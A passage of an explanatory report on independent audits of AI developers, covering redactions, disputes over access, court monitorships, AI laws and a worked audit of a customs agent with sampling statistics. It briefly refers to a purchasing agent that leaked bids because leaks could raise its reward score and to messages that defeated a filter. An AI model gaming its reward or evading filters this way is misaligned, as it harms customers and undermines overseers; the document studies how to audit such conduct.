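An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. However, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

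METR candidly admits to a concern about whether the next developer will work with it. A contract clause can stop OpenAI from changing a sentence, but it can't remove that concern. A monitor who reports to prosecutors has less reason to worry about this, because the company can't prevent the next settlement from requiring a monitor.

### Redactions that leave the finding intact

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. For example, the hospital's purchasing agent earned points for savings and lost points for leaks. The sizes of those rewards and penalties, and the share of leaks that the checker caught, may be trade secrets, but they are also the evidence that leaking bids could raise the agent's score.

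The auditor can often leave a trade secret out of the report and still include the finding. For example, the public report could state that the agent gained more on average from some leaks than it lost in penalties, without giving the numbers. If the developer wanted that sentence removed too, it would be hiding a fault rather than protecting a method. When deciding whether to remove a passage, the auditor can ask whether a rival could use it for anything other than criticising the developer.

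Even when a redaction is justified, readers need to know how much it matters. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI helps readers judge this, as did METR's permission to state whether its findings about Anthropic depended on redacted material. Readers learn very little from a note that "OpenAI made redactions." The auditor should also be able to explain, for example, that it removed four passages about training methods and that the published evidence only weakly supports its second conclusion without them.

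The auditor should write this explanation itself, because the developer may sincerely think a passage is unimportant even though the argument depends on it. The developer can check that the explanation does not reveal the secret.

### A full report to a regulator or a redacted one to the public

| | Full confidential report to a regulator | Redacted public report |
|---|---|---|
| What readers can check | The evidence, including trade secrets | The methods and findings that remain |
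| Who can respond | Officials with legal powers | Customers, insurers, researchers and legislators |
| The developer's main risk | A leak, or a successful request for the records | A rival or attacker learns something useful |
| How it can fail | Officials do nothing and nobody else knows | The redactions remove the evidence that matters |

Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for keeping a report from a regulator. A regulator doesn't compete with the developer, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison. A developer may have other objections, such as the fear that the regulator will use the report to prosecute it, but redacting the technical details would do little to address them.

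A confidential report is useful only if the official who reads it acts on it. Binance's monitor reports to FinCEN, yet Senator Blumenthal had to write to the agency to ask about the status of the reviews. A public report lets customers, such as hospitals, choose another supplier even if no official acts. It can also show that a regulator ignored a warning.

Most AI audits produce a public report, but no regulator receives the full version. If a developer removes a passage, often nobody outside the company and the audit team can judge whether the removal was justified. By contrast, prosecutors can check the evidence behind a monitor's report, but the public can't review their work.

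According to MINT Lab, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will, from 2028, require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A high-level summary may leave out what an outside expert would need to assess the audit, so outside scrutiny will depend largely on who can read the full report.

The auditor should write two versions of the report, a detailed one for the regulator and a redacted one for the public. For the purchasing agent, the regulator's version could include the reward rules, the messages that defeated the filter and the logs of each leaked bid. The public version could give the number of leaks, the number of orders tested, the model versions and an explanation of what the auditor left out. The auditor should also give the regulator a list of the differences, so that an official can challenge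 any redaction that protects the developer's reputation rather than a trade secret.

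## Resolving refusals of access

A company and its reviewer can disagree in good faith about whether a privilege claim, a foreign law or a trade secret justifies withholding information. In a monitorship under a court order, the judge decides. Under most other settlements, the prosecutor or regulator who required the monitor decides. An AI auditor usually has only a contract, so a developer's refusal is often final.

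### The steps after a refusal

The two sides settle most disputes by talking. If a bank says that ten years of email is too much, the monitor may settle for six months of email from two branches. If talks fail, the Justice Department's usual terms require the company to tell the monitor and the prosecutors in writing what it is withholding and on what legal basis. This discourages weak claims, because the company can't easily switch to a better reason later.

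Prosecutors can then back the monitor's request, narrow it or decline to pursue it. In 2010 Gary Grindler, the acting deputy attorney general, added a tenth principle to Morford's nine, under which a settlement should explain what role the Department could have in disputes between the company and the monitor. Under a consent decree or injunction, the monitor or the government can ask the judge for an order, and a company that disobeys it risks contempt.

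If a refusal has delayed the monitor, the government can usually extend the monitorship by up to a year at the company's expense. The last step is a finding that the company has breached the settlement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors normally make this finding themselves after hearing from the company. They can then revive the original charge and use the facts the company admitted.

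The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson settled a bribery case in 2019, but prosecutors later decided that it had failed to give them certain documents and information. Ericsson accepted an extra year of monitoring, and in March 2023 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $206 million. It had withheld the material from prosecutors rather than its monitor, but settlements normally require cooperation with both.

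Prosecutors seldom go this far over a few disputed files, because a convicted company can lose its government contracts and its employees can lose their jobs. The earlier steps therefore have to resolve nearly all refusals, which is difficult if the monitor's mandate is vague.

### Apple and Michael Bromwich

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise e-book prices. The Justice Department and a group of states wanted a monitor to spend ten years checking whether Apple obeyed the whole judgment. Cote (2014) recalls in *United States of America v. Apple Inc* that she would have preferred no monitor and invited Apple to show that it had reformed. Apple's evidence didn't satisfy her, so she ordered a two-year monitorship limited to assessing the company's antitrust compliance policies and training.

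The monitor's access terms were broader than his tasks. On reasonable notice, he could interview "any" Apple personnel, who could have counsel present, and copy "any" documents. Apple had ten days to send the government a written objection and could go to Judge Cote if it and the government failed to agree. But the injunction required the monitor to assess the policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and did not specify what he could do before then.

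Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, on 16 October. Six days later he asked for compliance documents and for interviews with directors and senior executives in mid-November. Apple objected that it was still rewriting its policies and that interviews before the 90 days were up would be premature and disruptive. Bromwich had understood from private conversations with Cote that she wanted a fast start.

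Apple and Bromwich also argued about fees. Bromwich proposed $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee for himself, and $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer to help him. Apple offered $800 and $700. Bromwich billed $138,432 for his first two weeks.

Bromwich suspected Apple of using its outside lawyers as a shield. He wrote to its chief executive, Tim Cook, and its general counsel, then to the whole board, asking for a relationship "unfiltered through outside counsel". By January he had interviewed 11 people, seven of them lawyers, for a total of 13 hours, and Apple had given him 303 pages of documents.

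#### The district court's orders and the limits on the mandate

In December Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship, and it later asked her to disqualify Bromwich. She refused both requests on 16 January 2014. She held that the 90 days gave Apple time to improve its policies, and that Bromwich was supposed to use that time to learn how the company worked. She also held that his hourly fee didn't disqualify him, because his pay didn't depend on what he found. She referred the fee dispute to a magistrate judge, and mediation reduced the hourly rate to $1,000.

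Apple then asked the federal appeals court in New York to suspend the monitorship. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Apple Inc* (2014) denied the request but adopted a narrow reading of the injunction, which the government had accepted at the hearing. Under this reading, Bromwich could assess Apple's compliance programmes and how it explained them to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could demand only the documents and interviews relevant to his task. For example, he could ask an executive what her training had taught her about talking to competitors, but not search her email for evidence of a new conspiracy.

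On 19 February Cote ordered Apple to produce, within a week, the documents Bromwich had requested. If Apple objected to his newest requests, it had to talk to him first, then talk to the Justice Department, and then send Cote a letter of at most two pages. Apple answered that it would decide for itself which documents fell within the mandate and withhold the rest. The next day Cote ruled that Apple could not make that decision "unilaterally", and told it to produce a privilege log for anything it claimed was privileged.

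#### The 2015 ruling

In *United States v. Apple Inc* (May 2015), the Second Circuit upheld the refusal to disqualify Bromwich but also criticised him. He had let the government file his sworn statement alongside its brief against Apple, which the court called "the opposite of best practice". His earlier monitorships had all come from voluntary settlements, and he had expected the same cooperation from a company that was fighting the case. The court also disliked the fee arrangement, because Apple's opponents approved the rate that Apple paid.

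Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the ruling but wrote separately to criticise Apple for barely using the procedure for objections. For example, Apple did not take the 90-day question to Cote until the period was almost over. When it did raise the question of whether employees could have lawyers present, she promptly confirmed that they could.

Both criticisms seem fair. The vague timing clause started the quarrel, and one sentence allowing introductory interviews could have prevented it. Bromwich overreached most clearly when he tried to bypass Apple's lawyers, even though the injunction let employees have counsel present. A monitor who wants some interviews without company lawyers should get that written into the agreement.

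Cote let the monitorship end in October 2015. Fortune (2015) reports that the government's lawyers told her Apple "never embraced a cooperative working relationship" with Bromwich. But in *United States of America v. Apple Inc*, Cote (2015) found that Apple had adopted the vast majority of his recommendations. Having a judge who could respond to a refusal of access within a day probably helped bring this about.

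### The United Auto Workers and Neil Barofsky

Neil Barofsky has much stronger powers as monitor of the United Auto Workers (UAW) than he has at UBS, where he has no judge to help him in his dispute with the bank. More than a dozen people involved in corruption at the union pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2019 and 2020. In January 2021 a court approved a consent decree that put the union under supervision for six years. Under the decree, the monitor must remove fraud, corruption and "unethical practices", and he has the same authority as the union's president and executive board to bring disciplinary charges. The union keeps control of bargaining with employers, except where oversight is necessary to prevent corruption.

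Between February and July 2024, Barofsky opened several investigations into board members. The union's president, Shawn Fain, and its secretary-treasurer, Margaret Mock, had accused each other of misusing their positions. A vice-president, Rich Boyer, had lost responsibility for negotiations with the carmaker Stellantis, allegedly because he refused requests that would have benefited Fain and his family.

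The union found from 10,000 to more than 100,000 electronic records matching each of Barofsky's requests. Barofsky said the union handed over only token portions at first because it wanted to check everything for privilege. The union said it had already produced 2 million pages, CBT News reports. In July each side asked the court to rule.

#### The privilege claims and the ruling

The decree bars the monitor from parts of board meetings that are privileged or concern bargaining strategy. The union argued that it could therefore review and withhold documents on the same grounds. It also argued that a power to bring charges did not include a power to investigate first. ArcaMax's *UAW's court filing highlights tension with federal monitor* quotes the union's lawyer calling the request "a takeover of the UAW's computer and email systems". Barofsky, the monitor, claimed the powers of a receiver,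 whom a court puts in charge of a company and who can waive the company's privilege.

The Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting in Part Monitor's Motion to Enforce Consent Decree*, which Judge David Lawson issued on 16 December 2024, gives Barofsky most of what he wanted. Lawson was not convinced by the comparison with a receiver, because the union still ran its own affairs. But he reasoned that the union's president could see all its records when investigating misconduct, and that the decree gave the monitor equivalent authority. If the leaders under investigation controlled the privilege, they could use it to block an inquiry into themselves.

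He ordered the union to produce unredacted documents without delay. The union could withhold only minutes and recordings of meetings that were privileged or about bargaining strategy, and had to list anything it withheld in a privilege log. It could not withhold emails that merely discussed such meetings.

In 2021 the court had already ordered, under Rule 502, that giving privileged documents to the monitor would not waive the privilege. Lawson's new order also addresses the risk of waiver by requiring Barofsky to warn the union before he passes on anything that might be privileged, even to the government. If the union objects, Barofsky needs the court's permission to share it.

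This lets the monitor read documents immediately while the union keeps its right to argue about disclosure. An AI auditor and a developer could agree to the same sequence for trade secrets. Using it for legal advice would be riskier without a Rule 502 order.

#### What the documents led to

By mid-January 2025, Barofsky had hundreds of documents that the union had tried to withhold, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAW Hands Over Records to Court Monitor Amid New Investigations* (2025). That June, he gave his findings on Fain and Mock in *Twelfth Status Report* (Barofsky, 2025). CBT News reports that he concluded Fain's chief of staff had colluded with the union's compliance director to falsify allegations against Mock. Mock and Boyer later regained their roles.

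In November 2025 Barofsky criticised a "toxic culture of division and retaliation" and warned that the union risked longer oversight, according to CBT News. His June 2026 report found that Fain had retaliated against Boyer. Fain denies this and says Barofsky holds a political grudge over the union's call for a ceasefire in Gaza, according to The Straits Times' *Federal monitor says UAW head Fain abused authority; Fain denies claims*. The Nation's *The War on the UAW*, which is sympathetic to the union, notes that the report appeared shortly before a leadership election in which Fain and Boyer were rivals, and that Barofsky's law firm billed the union more than $25 million between 2021 and 2025.

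Lawson's order settled which documents Barofsky could read, but not how widely he should investigate. A mandate to remove "unethical practices" can cover almost any quarrel between union leaders. Fain says he took the Stellantis work from Boyer because Boyer conceded too much to the company. If so, the dispute was about bargaining strategy, which the decree normally leaves to the union. But if Fain took the work away because Boyer refused personal favours, that was misconduct. A monitor has to investigate to find out which explanation is true, and by then some members may already think he is interfering.

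An auditor on a short engagement also needs someone who can rule on a refusal within days. The ruling on Barofsky's motion came more than five months after he filed it, which is longer than Apollo's whole pilot at OpenAI.

### Who can compel an AI developer

Few AI laws give a private auditor a right like Barofsky's. Some let officials demand information, while others regulate auditors or require a developer to hire one.

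| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Lets the European Commission demand information and access to general-purpose models | The Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission annual independent compliance audits | Audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
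| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would involve independent verification organisations in checking AI safety | A bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| White House Accord | Encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |

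#### The EU's powers

In AI auditing, the closest equivalent to a prosecutor's backing for a corporate monitor is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers under the Act over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, work in stages. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, the information it wants and the deadline.

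If that information is not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious risks from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

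Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act for those models.

These articles do not mention activations, gradients or interviews with employees. "Further appropriate technical means" could well cover activations, but a developer could contest that. The articles also do not mention legal privilege. In competition cases, EU courts protect advice from independent lawyers but not from in-house lawyers, and a developer would probably ask for at least the same protection. The Act is clearer on trade secrets. Article 78 requires officials to keep them confidential, which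 suggests that a developer cannot refuse access solely because information is a trade secret.

A private auditor can't use any of these powers unless the Commission appoints it. If a developer refuses an auditor access to a record, the auditor could still tell the AI Office which record it asked for and why, as long as its confidentiality agreement permits this. The Office could then request the record itself. The EU Code's promise of "appropriate" access also gives outside evaluators no power to enforce it.

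#### State laws in the United States

Illinois has the strongest American measure in the table, because it makes the audit itself compulsory. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Carly Tryens of AVERI, which endorsed the bill, argues that such rules call for security and privacy in audits but include little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants legislators to be ambitious in requiring deep, secure access.

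The Illinois duty may still give an auditor some bargaining power. If a developer withheld its incident files, the auditor could refuse to sign off, and the developer would have to explain why it lacked a complete audit. This would work only if the developer could not hire a more lenient firm instead. Brundage has suggested a rule under which developers "can pay but not select" their auditors, which would prevent this. The law may also face a challenge before 2028, since President Trump has signed an executive order against state AI regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

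New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and can redact trade secrets from what they publish. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require developers to give outside auditors access, so refusing would not normally break any rule.

California's two laws address the separate problem of how customers can tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. AB 1405 creates the registry, and SB 813 concerns verification organisations that would check AI developers against safety standards. Registration doesn't entitle an auditor to see anyone's logs. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Such an incentive can encourage cooperation, but a developer that doesn't want it can still refuse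 access.

Under most of these laws, an auditor should assume that attorney-client privilege still applies, because American courts are reluctant to read a statute as removing the privilege unless it does so clearly.

#### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Fathom, a policy non-profit, developed the idea of independent verification organisations, which the government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom also helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI supports the part of the bill that covers these organisations. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under the bill, which is not yet law, a licensed organisation would have more authority than an ordinary contractor, especially if its refusal to certify a developer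 had legal consequences.

The White House Accord is not legally enforceable. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but CNBC notes that it left open who would pay the evaluators, what access they would get and to whom they would report. A developer could therefore appoint an auditor, show it very little and still claim to have followed the accord. If the developer's public statements about the audit misled customers, a regulator might be able to bring a case under consumer-protection law, but probably only long after the audit.

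### What an auditor can do alone

Without a regulator or judge to turn to, an auditor's main power is to decide what it concludes and whether to put its name to the audit. It should still ask first for a substitute, such as coded logs or a test that the developer's engineers run while the auditor watches. If that fails, it can appeal to a senior executive or the board, who may worry more than the legal department about how a refusal will look.

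Financial auditors have long had rules for refusals of access. Under international auditing standards, an auditor whose client restricts the work must ask the client to lift the restriction, raise it with the board and look for other evidence. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that part. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must withdraw where practicable, or otherwise issue a disclaimer, stating that it can't give an opinion.

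#### Limited and withheld conclusions

Suppose the developer of the hospital's purchasing agent claims that the agent leaked no bids from January to June. How the auditor should respond depends on what access the developer refuses.

| What the developer refuses | What the auditor can reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Activations, when the audit concerns only past orders | Mention the refusal and conclude as usual |
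| All logs for June | Conclude on January to May and state that June is unverified |
| All deployment logs | Report the test results but withhold any conclusion about real use |
| Logs of one suspicious order, with explanations that keep changing | Report the refusal and consider withdrawing |

A qualified conclusion has to be specific, because the hospital learns almost nothing from "the developer limited our access." It would be much more useful for the auditor to report that it found no leaks in 4,000 logged orders from January to May, that the developer withheld the logs of 900 June orders, and that a supplier complained about a June order. The hospital could then demand the missing logs itself.

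The auditor should also distinguish a refusal from a limit that both sides agreed to beforehand. METR's July agreement with OpenAI, for example, excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI didn't break the agreement by leaving that question unanswered, but readers need to know that the investigation could not answer it.

A developer may also provide more information if the auditor would otherwise publish a description of what is missing. OpenAI supplied most of the Hugging Face transcripts only after METR had offered to finish its report by describing what was missing, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for supplying them.

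#### Withdrawal

An auditor should withdraw if the developer has misled it, if the refusals prevent it from concluding anything useful, or if the developer advertises the audit while preventing it. Staying in those cases would lend the developer the auditor's reputation. If the developer is honest about what it is withholding, it is usually better to stay and publish a qualified report, because an auditor that leaves loses the access it has and might not be replaced.

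Some auditors can afford to leave an engagement more easily than others. METR takes no money from AI companies and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million, so losing one engagement would not threaten its budget. An auditor that depends on developers' fees has to ask, as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian put it to CNBC, "Is my business going to dry up?"

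An auditor that withdraws silently also achieves little. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company has to report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. The auditor says publicly whether it accepts the company's account. An AI auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be able to say that it has left. The agreement should let it announce its departure and the kind of record it could not get, without revealing what the record contains.

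Customers can put pressure on a developer to give access where the law does not. The hospital group is particularly well placed to do this because the logs concern its own orders. If its contract with the developer lets its auditor see them, the developer would risk losing the group's business, as well as a favourable report, by refusing.

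## A worked access agreement for an AI agent audit

This section uses an invented case. A developer sells an AI agent to American customs brokers, the licensed firms that file import papers for other businesses. The agent reads the invoice and shipping documents for a consignment, chooses a tariff code, and fills in a declaration with the goods' value and country of origin. Last year it prepared 5 million declarations. The developer claims that the agent obeyed US customs law all year, and that its engineers corrected every legal fault within 30 days of learning about it. The brokers want an independent auditor to check both claims.

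The auditor and the developer first have to agree on what counts as a violation. A declaration is an obvious violation if its value, origin or tariff code contradicts the documents the agent read. But an accurate declaration can also be unlawful if the agent had no right to prepare it. *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 US Customs and Border Protection ruled that an unnamed foreign company had done "customs business" without a broker's licence. The company's services included a tool that scanned shipping documents and an AI system that suggested tariff codes. *CBP clarifies limits for importer services tech platforms* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) says the legal definition covers preparing any part of a document meant for filing with the agency. If an importer used the agent without a broker, even a correct declaration might be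 a violation. The auditor therefore needs logs that show who the customer was, who approved the filing and what the agent wrote.

### The terms

| Subject | Term | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The auditor may see any record that bears on the two claims, including logs, model versions and incident files. It draws its own samples from the brokers' lists of filings. The developer deletes nothing relevant until six months after the report. | The auditor can't list files it doesn't know exist. |
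| Model access | The developer runs the version the brokers use on its own servers, with raw chain of thought, token probabilities, fine-tuning and filters that the auditor can switch off. The auditor may request activations if it can't explain a result. | The claims concern past filings, so logs matter more than model internals. |
| Interviews | The auditor may speak privately to anyone who worked on the agent. The developer may not ask what they said or punish them for it. | Staff may know of faults that nobody recorded. |
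| Privilege | The developer may withhold legal advice but not facts, and must list every document it withholds. A neutral lawyer reads a random 60. If more than three are not privileged, the lawyer reads the rest at the developer's expense. | A sample is cheap, and the prospect of a full review discourages weak claims. |
| Foreign data | If foreign law stops a record from leaving a country, the developer names the law and counts the affected logs. A local reviewer chosen by the auditor reads a random sample there. | The count and the sample limit how much the missing logs could hide. |
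| Publication | The auditor writes the report and lists what it did not see. The developer has 14 days to mark trade secrets and customers' data, and 30 days to repair any fault that others could exploit. | The developer can protect its secrets but can't veto a finding. |
| Disputes | The developer answers each request within five working days and gives a specific reason for any refusal. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator they chose beforehand decides within ten more. | A slow ruling could arrive after the audit has ended. |

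The model access is roughly Access Level AL2. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives some experimental support for prioritizing records over activations in this audit. The study varied how deeply a simulated auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, but deeper access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input.

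Estimating how often an agent breaks the law is more like measuring unequal treatment. Both experiments used small classifiers, though, so their results may not carry over to a large agent. Goyal and colleagues also found that auditors can sometimes make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. If the developer refused to share activations, the auditor could therefore ask for more test runs in return.

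The publication term resembles one that Anthropic accepted in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and the customs auditor should ask for the same right. The auditor should also mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, as METR tried to do in its May review of Anthropic's risk report.

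The repair period meets a reasonable request from developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time before publication to fix the problems assessors find. The period needs a fixed end, or a developer could delay the report by repairing the fault slowly.

Unlike OpenAI's terms with Transluce, the invented agreement provides for an outside arbitrator to settle disputes. If the customs developer ignored the arbitrator, the auditor could tell the brokers or withdraw. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will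 also publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and any auditor could do the same at no cost.

### What 30,000 clean logs show

Suppose first that all 5 million logs are available, one for each declaration. The auditor draws 30,000 at random and finds no violations. The logs it didn't draw may still contain some, so it needs to work out how many there could be.

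If a share *p* of all logs contained a violation, the chance of drawing one clean log would be 1 − *p*, and the chance of drawing 30,000 in a row would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 30,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/30,000, or 0.01%. At any higher rate, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 0.01% the 95% upper bound. Out of 5 million declarations, it allows for up to 500 violations.

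Dividing three by the sample size in this way is called the rule of three. Drug companies use it when a particular side effect has not appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The rule works only if the sample is random. If the developer had picked the 30,000 logs, the auditor could infer little from them about the rest. But the violations don't have to be spread evenly. Even if all 500 came from one importer, a random sample of this size would contain three of them on average.

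A single violation in the sample would raise the bound to only about 0.016%, but it would also disprove the claim that the agent obeyed the law all year.

### When foreign law excludes 2% of the logs

Now suppose that 100,000 of the logs, or 2%, concern goods from Swiss exporters and contain the exporters' prices and suppliers. The developer keeps these logs in Zurich. It shows the auditor a Swiss lawyer's opinion that sending them to an American firm would be a crime, because it would reveal business secrets to a foreign company. The auditor therefore draws its 30,000 logs from the other 4.9 million.

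The auditor now has no evidence about the Swiss logs, and in the worst case every one of them contains a violation. To find the worst-case rate for all the logs, it multiplies the bound for each group by that group's share of the total:

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.01%

Excluding one log in 50 makes the bound about 200 times as high and raises the possible number of violations from 500 to about 100,490. Doubling the main sample to 60,000 logs would hardly help, since the bound would still be above 2%.

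The developer could object, probably rightly, that nobody seriously believes every Swiss declaration was unlawful, but the auditor can't assume that the Swiss logs resemble the others. American duties depend partly on where goods come from, so the agent may have had more to gain from misstating the origin of Swiss goods. The bound is also the same whether the legal objection is sound or an excuse.

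A local review solves most of the problem. A reviewer in Zurich who knows US customs law reads 3,000 of the Swiss logs, drawn at random, and tells the auditor only that none contained a violation. By the rule of three, the bound for the Swiss logs falls from 100% to 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The overall bound becomes:

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 0.1% ≈ 0.012%

This allows for about 590 violations, not many more than if the auditor could have sampled everything. Reviewing even 300 Swiss logs would have reduced the overall bound to about 0.03%, so a developer who says a full local review is too expensive has little reason to refuse a small one.

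The confidence level is lower, however, because the result depends on two samples. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%. The auditor can therefore claim at least 90% confidence in the combined figure. To claim 95%, it would calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, using a more general formula such as the one in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. It would then divide about 3.7, instead of 3, by each sample size, which raises the overall bound to about 0.0145%.

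### Violations that reviewers miss

All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the customs reviewers notice only 80% of the violations they see, the auditor has to divide its bound by 0.8, which raises the bound from 0.012% to about 0.015%. If they notice half, the bound doubles to about 0.024%.

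Reading the 33,000 logs at five minutes each would take 2,750 hours, so the auditor will probably use AI for a first pass. This makes missed violations more likely, since AI readers can be unreliable, as they were in the Hugging Face investigation.

The auditor can estimate what share of violations its reviewers catch by hiding 100 altered declarations, some of them in Zurich, among the real ones. If the reviewers find 80, the estimate is 80%, as long as the altered declarations are about as hard to spot as real violations.

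Some false declarations leave no sign in the logs. If an importer's invoice understates the price of a shipment, the agent may copy that price accurately and the log will look lawful. The auditor should therefore state that its bound covers only violations that a reviewer could detect from the documents the agent had. The auditor can also check whether customs officers corrected any of the sampled declarations after inspecting the goods.

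### Sampling the privilege log

The auditor needs the incident files to check the claim that the engineers corrected every fault within 30 days, but the developer is withholding 400 documents in those files as privileged. The neutral lawyer reads a random sample of 60 and finds that 9 are not privileged. That is 15% of the sample, so the best estimate is that the developer has wrongly withheld 60 of the 400 documents.

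Another random 60 documents would probably have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how large such differences usually are:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 60) × √(340 / 399) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

The second square root makes the standard error a little smaller because the lawyer has already read 60 of the 400 documents. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 6.7% to 23.3%, or 27 to 93 documents. This formula is only approximate with so few mistakes in the sample, and an exact calculation gives 31 to 102 documents.

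Even the low end of that range is too high for the auditor to endorse the claim about corrections. One of the unread documents might be an engineer's message from March about a fault that the developer says it discovered in June. The interval estimates how many documents the developer wrongly withheld, but not how important they are.

The auditor should demand the nine documents immediately. Nine mistakes also exceeds the agreed limit of three, so the auditor should insist that the lawyer read the other 340 documents. At ten minutes each, this would take about 57 hours, and the developer would have little basis for calling that an unreasonable burden.

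The auditor should also check what the nine documents have in common. If seven of them concern the same fault, the developer may have been trying to hide it. If they concern unrelated subjects, careless labelling is more likely. If the developer refuses the full review, the auditor should publish the estimate and its interval but give no opinion on whether the engineers corrected faults in time.

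If the lawyer had found no mistakes in the 60 documents, that would have been reassuring but not conclusive. By the rule of three, about 20 of the 400 documents could still have been wrongly withheld.

### Warning signs

The auditor should look more closely if:

- the developer wants to search for the relevant logs itself and won't let the auditor draw them at random
- the developer can't say how many records a legal exclusion covers
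- a legal objection first appears after the auditor asks about a particular declaration
- the logs will expire before the audit ends
- nobody can confirm that the brokers use the version under test
- employees need permission before they talk to the auditor
- the developer can approve the report, or can stop the auditor from listing what it did not see
- the auditor has other business with the developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic through a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*
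- the reviewers find no violations, but nobody has tested whether they would recognise one
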